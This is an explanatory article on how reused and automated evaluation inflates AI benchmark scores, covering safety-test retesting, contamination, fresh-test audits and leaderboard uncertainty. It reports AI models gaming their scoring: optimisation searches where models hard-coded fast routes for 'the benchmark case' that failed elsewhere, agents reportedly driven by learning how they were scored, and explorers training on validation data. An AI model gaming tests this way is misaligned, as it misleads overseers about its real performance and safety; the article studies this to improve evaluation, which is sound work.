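The attempts may not be independent. An unchanged model will give much the same answers to the same prompts, so retesting it on them barely raises its chance of passing. But a developer that sees which prompts its model failed can train it to handle those prompts and no others. The model's chance of passing may then be far higher than the formula gives, although it is hardly any safer.

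A safety test ought to lead developers to fix their models and come back, so forbidding second attempts would be a mistake. The organiser can instead make each retest harder. Suppose a model counts as unsafe if it gives a harmful answer to at least 2% of a certain kind of prompt, and passes only if it answers every test prompt safely. If the organiser accepts a total risk of 5% that an unsafe model will pass, it can allow half of that risk for the first attempt, a quarter for the second, and so on, using more prompts each time.

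| Attempt | Greatest chance that an unsafe model passes | Fresh prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 183 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 217 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 252 |
| 4 | 0.31% | 286 |

The total risk stays below 5% however many times the developer retests, provided that every test uses new prompts. Each retest needs only about 34 more prompts than the last. The burden on safe developers is small, since a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has an 83% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 97% chance of passing within two.

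If the developer hasn't changed the model, the organiser has no reason to treat a retest as a new test and should add its results to the earlier ones. Over 14 tests of 183 prompts each, a model that is unsafe 2% of the time would give about 51 harmful answers, so one clean test among the 14 would not make it look safe.

Published standards for safety testing focus more on the pass mark than on the number of attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At a minimum, a developer must state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. This makes it harder to change the pass mark after a bad result, but a developer can still keep the pass mark fixed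 and run the test until the model passes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. It proposes that evaluators register the types of harm, the sampling method, the decision criteria and the lowest rate of harm the test could reliably detect. It argues that the outside evaluator METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety policy all do more to check whether results carry over to other situations than whether there were enough trials to support the conclusion. None of the paper's four proposed reforms limits repeat attempts, although registering the sampling method could cover them if evaluators included the number of attempts.

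In tests of dangerous abilities, the developer usually wants a low score, so the rules should guard against scores that are unusually low by chance. A model that fails to produce a working weapon design in nine runs but succeeds in the tenth has the ability. The evaluator should therefore base the decision on the strongest run, and the developer should have to hand over all ten.

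## Evaluating agents and automated searches that learn the scoring

Limits on submissions work best when each attempt takes a developer some effort. An automated search removes most of that effort: a program prompts an AI model for a change, scores the result, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. The number of attempts then depends mainly on how much computing the developer can afford. If the test questions are public, the organiser never sees these attempts.

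The boost from picking the best score still grows slowly with the number of variants tested. In the earlier example of a 500-task benchmark with correlated errors, luck adds about 1.8 points to the best of 27 identical variants and about 3.5 points to the best of 10,000. Adaptive reuse, as in the coin-toss attack, is the greater danger because an automated search builds on whatever scored higher, even if no one intends to game the test.

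### Programs fitted to the benchmark

Gallego's speed tests, in which 16 of 53 wins failed to carry over, show how this happens. The 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, each involved writing a fast program for a graphics chip. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working program and had 10 to 15 rounds to improve it.

After each round, the model received its program's speed and any errors in a few configurations, such as three input sizes. A new version replaced the old one only if its combined score was higher. After the last round, Gallego ran the best-scoring version in a configuration the search had not used. A program counted as a win if it ran at least 5% faster than the starting program in the measured configurations. The win carried over if the program was also correct and at least 5% faster in the new configuration.

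The programs had to read settings such as the input size while running, so they could also check for the particular values in the benchmark. In one task, a setting was always 2 in the measured configurations. Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast route for that value, which it called "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original in the measured configurations but 10% slower in the fresh one, where the setting was 3. Gallego calls this fingerprinting, and sorts the cases into grades:

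| Grade | What happened | Programs | Example: speed-up when measured | Same program, fresh configuration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The search tuned the program for the measured configurations and neglected others | 9 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| B | The program gave wrong answers in a configuration that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
| C | The program had special code for the fresh configuration, which the instructions had revealed | 4 | 10.4× | 15.7× |
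| D | The method suited the sizes or statistical pattern of the measured data | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign | The improvement was real, but the fresh configuration left no room for a speed-up | 2 | 1.40× | 1.01× |

The four grade C programs passed the final check, so they are not among the 16 failures. With these four included, at least 18 of the 53 wins involved fingerprinting or overfitting.

Grade C arose by accident, because the instructions for three cryptographic tasks named the fresh configuration. Gallego reran those tasks with all three models, with and without the disclosure. With the disclosure, four of the nine programs had special code for the fresh configuration, and the same four model-and-task pairs produced no such code without it. The disclosure therefore changed how the models wrote their programs, but it did not raise the overall pass rate on the final check, which was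 7 of 9 with the disclosure and 8 of 9 without it.

Keeping a configuration secret doesn't help much if a model can guess it. Cryptographic standards allow only a few values for some settings, and a program can have special code for each. Input sizes of 192 and 1,536 worked better as checks, because some programs had special code only for the powers of two in the benchmark. Changing the statistical pattern of the data also exposed overfitting that checks for particular values could not have revealed.

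The final check also has to measure speed. Eight of the nine grade A programs gave correct answers in the fresh configuration but ran slower than the programs they had replaced. Searching the code for suspicious conditions is easy and finds the obvious cases, but it would have missed one Opus 4.7 program that had no such condition. That program doubled the measured speed but ran at a third of the original speed in the fresh configuration.

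The 30% failure rate is imprecise. With 53 wins, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 44%, even if the wins are independent. Gallego used one chip and ran each model once per task, except for three Opus 4.7 runs that were repeated. One repeat produced the same slowdown in the fresh configuration through a different shortcut, one again produced a sound program, and one yielded no improvement. The grades are less certain than the failures. An AI model assigned them and the study's authors reviewed them, but a second AI grader agreed on only 15 of 21 cases.

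Three measured configurations are also far too few to guarantee an accurate score. By Gallego's formula, it would take about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback, and 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models received, to be 95% confident that the score of a ten-round search differs from its true level by no more than a tenth of the scale.

### Deciding which changes to accept

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method for determining which improvements are real when an AI system repeatedly modifies itself. The search can use its own development data freely, but each change is accepted or rejected based on a separate evaluation set. The search receives only that decision, never a score on the evaluation set.

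REUSE compares a changed system with the current one on the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. If the change made no real difference, each system should win about half of these tasks. With 100 such tasks, an ordinary test at the 5% level would accept the change if the changed system won at least 59.

That threshold is too low for a long search, because each test is another chance for a candidate to pass by luck, and later candidates depend on earlier decisions. But REUSE, like the Ladder, gives so little feedback that it can count every possible feedback history. It divides one error budget among all the candidates those histories could lead to, so its guarantee holds whichever history occurs.

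Suppose the search is in round t, has had p changes accepted, and proposes K candidates per round. With an overall error limit of α, each candidate gets an error allowance of

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. REUSE spends half the allowance on the decision and half on a lower bound for the size of the improvement.

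With α at 5% and one candidate per round, the first candidate needs 63 wins out of 100. If two changes have been accepted by the tenth round, there are 36 possible histories with that many acceptances, and the next candidate needs 75 wins. These thresholds give at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the whole search is a real improvement.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts forest types from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The team ran each method 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 times with 10,000. They used 50,000 other examples to estimate the true effect of each accepted change, and counted it as a false acceptance if it brought no improvement on those examples.

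| Method | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain, 10,000 examples | False acceptances in 30 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the highest score | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Split the 5% evenly over all 1,600 possible tests | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

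Accepting the highest score did just as well in the end, although nearly a fifth of the changes it accepted with 2,000 examples were false. The false changes did little harm because even the worst lowered performance by only 0.9 points, and the gains from the good ones outweighed the losses. On this task, REUSE made each accepted change trustworthy but didn't produce a better system. Being able to trust a change matters more when it is risky to deploy or when someone wants to report it as progress.

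With 2,000 examples, the error budget alone doesn't explain why REUSE gained so much more than an even split. REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the evaluation set. In ten further runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested a candidate in every round. That version also made no false acceptances, but with 2,000 examples it accepted only about one change per run.

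The guarantee also requires an evaluation set that did not influence the system's development. A benchmark built from public code may fail this condition before the search begins, because the model's training data may have included the answers.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on that set became a standard part of model launches.

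OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination (models had seen tasks or solutions in training).

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task hadn't mentioned. For example, one task's tests accepted only solutions that gave a new function a particular name, which a programmer had no reason to choose. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had various faults.

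The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were especially likely to be faulty. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left to measure further progress.

Some of the recent progress may also have come from memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These were worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in those six months. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI does not estimate how much contamination raised each model's score.

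OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement and called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models.

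The high pass rate was a warning sign. Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task and no broken ones scores 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass about a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, while others require the model to guess or remember something the task doesn't mention.

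### An audit trail for coding leaderboards

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what the organiser did to limit leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. If some tasks are cleaner than others, the organiser would publish a second score for the cleaner ones.

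Organisers should also keep detailed records of agent runs, because an agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its attempts. The records should include the exact version of the model, harness and tasks, the tools and internet access available, and the computing budget. For an automated search, they should include every candidate and all the feedback the search received. Gallego published such records, so other researchers can check the grades. Transcripts of what agents did are also worth keeping, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents in a security evaluation seemed driven mainly by learning how they were scored.

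Answers can leak to an agent through its training data, through a web search during the test, or through a harness that accidentally includes them in the prompt. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, checked all three routes for nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They couldn't rule out any route for any benchmark but confirmed leaks in only four, all through the harness. An audit trail should record possible and confirmed leaks separately, since failing to find a leak doesn't show that a leak was impossible.

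Yang and colleagues also show how hard it is to prove that a model remembers a benchmark. They paired 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with similar repairs that were not in SWE-bench but came from the same projects, and asked GPT-4.1 which files needed changing. It succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. Chance could explain the gap, since its 95% interval ran from −3 to 23 points. The comparison repairs were public, so GPT-4.1 may have seen those too.

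Rescoring entries without the contaminated tasks can show how much contamination affects a ranking. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes were probably in each model's training data, which left 149 to 174 of the 500. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. The top ten entries kept the same order apart from ties, so contamination seems to have affected their scores in mostly the same way. That isn't surprising, since seven of the ten used models from the Claude 4 family.

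Part of the fall in score came from the remaining tasks being harder, not from contamination. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours made up 14% of the smaller set, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Weighting the leading entry's results to match the original difficulty mix gives 77.6%, which reduces the fall from 4.1 points to 1.2. The smaller set also has only 174 tasks, so the standard error is about 3.3 points. A second score should therefore come with the difficulty mix of its tasks and its own margin of error.

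Other researchers can calculate a second score only if they know which tasks to leave out. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. So nobody outside the company can work out how existing models would rank on the tasks its reviewers considered sound.

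## Checking whether a benchmark has been overfitted

To rescore models without the contaminated tasks, an organiser must first identify those tasks. Outsiders usually can't, because most developers don't publish how much their training data overlap with public tests and nobody else has the data to check, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note in *Position* (2025). A new test avoids this problem. If a model's score reflects real ability, the model should do about as well on new questions of the same kind, whatever it was trained on.

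### Running a fresh-test audit

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write new questions by the original method, with the same sources, instructions and checks, and keep them private.
2. Choose the models. Include several from each leading developer and a few that came out before the old test did.
3. Run every model on both tests with the same settings.
4. Look separately at how far scores fall overall, whether the order changes, and whose models fall more than others of similar strength.

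A fall on its own proves little, because the new questions may be harder even if their writers followed the old instructions exactly. Suppose an audit gives these results:

| Model | Old test | Fresh test | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model, released before the benchmark | 66% | 62% | 4 points |
| Developer A's model | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Developer B's model | 82% | 75% | 7 points |

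Nobody can have tuned the older model to the benchmark, so its score must have fallen because the new questions are harder or by chance. Developer A's model falls by the same amount, so there is no reason to suspect overfitting. Developer B's model falls by 3 points more and loses its lead. Those extra 3 points are the sign of overfitting, and the distortion is unequal because it inflated only Developer B's score. If both new models had fallen by 7 points, that would have been a sign of a shared distortion instead.

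One model's score can easily fall 3 points more than another's by chance. With 500 questions in each test and scores around 80%, one model's fall has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The difference between two models' falls has a standard error of about 1.8 points, even if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75. With 2,000 questions in each test, that second standard error would be 0.9 points, and a 3-point difference would be fairly strong evidence. Testing several models from each developer also helps, because the same pattern in five models is much stronger evidence than a single result.

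### Image benchmarks and Kaggle contests

The best-known audit is reassuring about ordinary reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories. Researchers had used both image benchmarks heavily for almost a decade. The team followed the original procedures closely and ran a broad range of models on the old and new images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

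But the order of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less accuracy on the new images. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test to about 1.1. So if one model scored 90% on the old CIFAR-10 test and 80% on the new one, a model that scored 95% on the old test would typically score about 88.5% on the new one, a drop of 6.5 points instead of 10.

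Overfitting should have made the best models lose the most accuracy, because they were mostly the newest and their builders had the most past results to learn from. In the team's first attempt, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), older designs lost about 8 points and the best model lost about 4. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drops in accuracy came from slightly harder new images, not from reuse of the test set.

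A rebuilt test can't fully separate the two explanations, because harder images might widen the gaps between models enough to hide mild overfitting. Another 2019 study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, avoids this problem by using 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but scores on the private part determine the winner. Since both parts come from the same pool, neither should be harder, and a model that does clearly better on the public part has probably overfitted it.

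Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed close, and the exception had not split its data properly. They then compared scores for only the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests, which had between 5,859 and 35,247 entries each. The public and private scores matched closely in two of these contests and differed by about 1 point in the other two, one of which had higher private scores.

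Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps. One was the contest with the faulty split, and the other four had very little test data. One of those four had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 10,000 examples, twenty times the size of SWE-bench Verified, is a reasonable minimum for a test that people will reuse.

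They found traces of overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance would predict, especially among the top entries. The gaps were smallest among teams' first entries. Contestants using the same software, and so building similar models, could explain some of this. In a contest with 200,000 examples, a gap can be statistically significant but far too small to matter.

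Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left changes in rank, which Kaggle users call "shake-up", out of their analysis. If hundreds of entries have nearly the same score, chance will reorder them on the private test data even without overfitting. Before blaming a developer for a change in rank, an auditor should likewise check whether the models' scores differ by more than their margins of error.

The Kaggle design is also the easiest way to prepare for an audit. An organiser that sets aside a random part of its questions at the start, and never returns scores on it, can later compare scores on the two parts without writing new questions or having to match their difficulty to the old ones.

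### A rebuilt mathematics test

A language model's training data may also include the test itself. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems published by OpenAI in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new version, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 problems without AI help, working from GSM8K examples with a set number of steps. Other people then solved each problem independently, and the team dropped any with conflicting answers. After further review, the team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models struggle with large numbers.

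The team checked in three ways whether the new problems matched the old ones from GSM8K. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, both trained only on data from before GSM8K's release, did about equally well on both sets. The timed test was too small to rule out a difference of several points, but none of the checks suggests that the new problems were harder.

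In spring and summer 2024, the models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, large or small, did worse on GSM1k. Several little-known models near the top of a leaderboard for open models also scored substantially lower on it. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about the same on both benchmarks, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. GSM8K's scores therefore favoured some developers over others, whereas the image benchmarks' scores had hardly done so.

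Even the overfitted models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Memorisation explains only part of the falls in score. Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, but the correlation was a modest 0.36. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having memorised the problems. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, even though their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Choosing a version by its score is much the same as testing many variants privately and releasing the best.

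A leak can be harmless because, according to *The Contamination Paradox*, whether a model memorises a test depends on its size and on how much memorising the test reduces its errors in training. Bordt and colleagues had earlier found that leaked tests had little or no effect on models trained on as much text, relative to their size, as frontier systems. Finding test questions in the training data is therefore a reason to run a fresh test, but it doesn't show how much the score is inflated.

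### Why reuse may do so little harm

In theory, an attacker can learn much of an answer key from a few hundred scores. Researchers have proposed several reasons why ordinary developers rarely learn nearly as much.

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the best result so far, which limits what they learn from the scores much as the Ladder does. A review by Bertran and colleagues includes other explanations. Mania and colleagues point out that competing models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a thousand submissions may contain only a few dozen substantially different attempts. Feldman and colleagues show that tests with many possible answers per question are harder to exploit. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only once in a thousand on ImageNet, so scores on random guesses reveal far less about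 ImageNet's answers.

In Zrnic and Hardt's account of how people use feedback, someone who gives most weight to recent results, or stays close to an earlier design, uses much less of the available information than an attacker would. Arora and Zhang argue that successful methods have short descriptions. If a colleague could rebuild a model from a couple of lines, it can contain little that is specific to the test set, even if the researcher has seen thousands of scores.

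### Rebuilding models from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested this last explanation in June 2026, using AI agents in place of researchers. Agents suit the purpose because a new one remembers nothing of earlier experiments. The team gave three jobs to separate copies of Claude Opus:

1. An explorer repeatedly changed a training program and saw each new model's score on a validation set, the reused test in this experiment.
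2. A compressor read the explorer's records and described the method in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A reproducer received only that description, the training data and some starter code, and built the model again.

The eight datasets covered census records, simulated gene data, film reviews, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. The explorers found 41 improvements. Working from 32-token descriptions, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, for 38 of them. The other three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For film reviews, a short prompt that named a public language model and a few training settings was enough. A language model with about 30 unusual design choices could still be reproduced from a 16-token description, but the result was much worse with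 eight tokens.

Reproducers that received no description only matched the explorers' first attempts, so the reproducers didn't already know the best methods. The explorers' scores also stayed close to their scores on a holdout set that no agent could use.

The team then repeated the search with one-bit feedback instead of scores. Over three runs with each kind of feedback, the explorers given one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those given scores on all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, the final scores had guaranteed 95% margins of up to 2.5 points, and the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

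If the explanation is right, gains from overfitting should disappear after compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues let explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. In some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For CIFAR-10 they used 200 images, a tenth of them mislabelled. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

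Reproducers working from 128-token descriptions exposed every one of these:

| | Reproducer fell more than 5% short | Reproducer came close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
| Honest checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The method thus caught every overfitted checkpoint (100% sensitivity) and cleared 58 of the 64 that were not overfitted (91% specificity). A failed reproduction would be weaker evidence where overfitting is rare. If one checkpoint in twenty were overfitted, only about 36% of the failures would come from overfitted checkpoints.

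These results fit the short-description explanation well, but the overfitting was crude. An agent that trains on the validation examples is much easier to catch than a developer that picks the luckiest of 27 variants. The 5% tolerance is also wider than most leaderboard leads. A model with 94% accuracy could lose 4 points and still pass. The formal guarantee for the reproduced models is loose too. For a 32-token description and an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin is about 6 points either way with 50,000 validation examples and nearly 20 with 5,000.

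An organiser could use the method in a contest where everyone trains on the same data, but not for a frontier model, because the organiser would need the developer's training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

### Why commercial leaderboards may fare worse

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test reuse make results more reliable, but their evidence comes from Kaggle contests. Contestants had good reason not to overfit, because the prizes depended on private scores they couldn't see. The evidence may not apply to AI developers, who win customers and publicity with the public score itself and may never face a fresh test.

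They also describe a gap of less than 1 point as small. That is fair when judging whether a field has progressed over several years, but a smaller gap can decide first place on a leaderboard. An average over thousands of entries can also show little overfitting even if two or three teams overfitted badly. An AI organiser has to care about those teams because they may be the ones at the top.

Overfitting can also happen without commercial pressure. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, which found that adjusting a model's settings on the same validation data often leads to it. The overfitting was usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

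Most of the evidence that reused tests stay reliable also comes from leaderboards with a single score, so it may not apply to benchmarks with several criteria, which Allouah and Duchi found easier to attack.

### Training for the type of task

A fresh test made by the original method has the same format as the old one, so it can't reveal a gain from practising that format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of gain in 56 base models (models before post-training) using GSM8K and MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

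Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, developers had begun to mix question-and-answer material into their training data or choose data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics problems, and found no significant difference between old and new models.

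The team also changed the question format. The newer models had no clear lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in which models normally complete a sentence instead of choosing a letter. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the team ran it in the sentence-completion format. Memorised questions can't easily explain these results, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice without knowing much more.

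The practice changed the rankings a great deal. Models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places. Putting the 56 models in random order would move each by about 19 places on average, so the average move on GSM8K was about 40% of that.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The paper likewise recommends giving all models the same practice before comparing them.

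This takes extra computing and a lot of suitable practice material. The organiser also needs the model's weights or a way to train it through the developer's service. Running the same questions in a second format takes fewer resources and may be enough to show that a lead depends on the format.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) suggests that giving every model practice on a task need not erase real differences between them. On reasoning tests, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After a round of reinforcement learning to make every model familiar with the task, the gap almost vanished, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

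### What a saturated benchmark shows

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined 60 text benchmarks. For each, they took the gap between the first and fifth scores and divided it by its standard error to get R. Their saturation index is

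e^(−R²)

The saturation index is 1 when the top five models are tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. On such a test, if the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the gap would be more than four standard errors and the index would be almost zero. When the team used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although their order from most to least saturated changed little.

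Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Age had a weaker effect in the raw figures, where the saturated share rose from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests were about equally saturated.

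Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were as saturated as public ones, and conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But their sample had only four private benchmarks. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, there is about a 7% chance that none of four would be, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. The finding is a reason not to rely on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful for years, but it doesn't show that secrecy fails to stop memorisation.

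Saturation is also poor evidence of gaming. Scores can bunch together because the models have mastered the task, the test is too small, faulty questions cap the score, or every developer has trained for the test to the same degree. Unequal gaming can spread scores out and make a benchmark seem to distinguish models better than it does. Saturation does make gaming easier, since a lucky gain of half a point can move a model up several places when the leaders are almost level.

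### Scores and rankings

Hardt, who worked on both the Kaggle study and *Training on the Test Task*, doesn't think these faults make benchmarks useless. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview quotes Hardt as calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that Hardt considers them broken but fixable. Hardt's main defence is that rankings can hold even where absolute scores don't. The clearest example is the ImageNet rebuild, where a model's published accuracy was a poor guide to its accuracy on new images, but the higher-scoring of two models was nearly always the better one on the new images too.

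The defence works best when a distortion affects all models similarly. ImageNet favoured this because its models normally learned from the same training images. Language-model developers choose their own training data, and they differ in how much of it resembles the test. This difference is why rankings in Hardt's own study with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner could move by up to 21 places. Giving every model the same test-related training before evaluation partly restores the ImageNet conditions.

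A ranking can also be stable overall while the order at the top changes. If 50 models score between 30% and 90%, distorting some scores by a few points more than others will hardly affect the overall order, but it can easily change which of the top three comes first. Hardt's argument is therefore more useful to a researcher asking whether a new method beats one from three years ago than to a buyer choosing between this month's leaders.

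## Reporting rankings with their selection error

A buyer choosing between this month's leaders needs to know how much of each lead could be luck. The margin of error usually shown beside each score is misleading for a model that readers notice because it came first, though it is correct for a model picked before the test.

### Why a margin for each model is not enough

Any given score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but once the scores are ranked, the top one is probably too high, and among equally good models the lowest is probably too low. *SOTA or Luck?* calls this rank-induced bias. It extends the winner's curse to every place in the ranking, and it arises even if each developer enters one model and tests it once.

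Suppose two models have true pass rates of 50% and 50.5%, and each attempts 500 tasks. In simulations, the higher score averaged 51.5%, but the model that achieved it had a true pass rate of 50.3% on average. The weaker model came first 43% of the time.

An ordinary margin of error around the best score from several versions of a system is centred too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* simulates testing 50 equally good versions on 500 questions. A conventional 95% interval around the best score contained the true level in only 49% of trials, and in the rest the whole interval lay above it. The intervals were already wider than the actual variation in the best score required, so the right correction was to shift them down rather than widen them.

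Separate margins also ignore that when models face the same tasks, an easy or hard set can raise or lower their scores together. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks written by experts, instead compares models task by task. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 9.7, so the data don't show which is better. Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 25.3. These paired comparisons separated the models into four tiers, a clearer separation than the overlap between their individual intervals would suggest.

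*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses a simpler rule. It counts models as indistinguishable from the leader if they reach the lower end of the leader's 95% interval. Readers learn much more from this than from a bare ranking. But when models tend to fail on the same tasks, the rule can put too many of them in the top group.

### Correcting a score for its rank

*SOTA or Luck?* proposes a fuller report called RULER, short for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. An organiser can compute it from a table of every model's result on every task, without running any model again. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the steps are:

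1. Draw 268 tasks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and keep all the models' results on a drawn task together. (268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.)
2. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model now in first place and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
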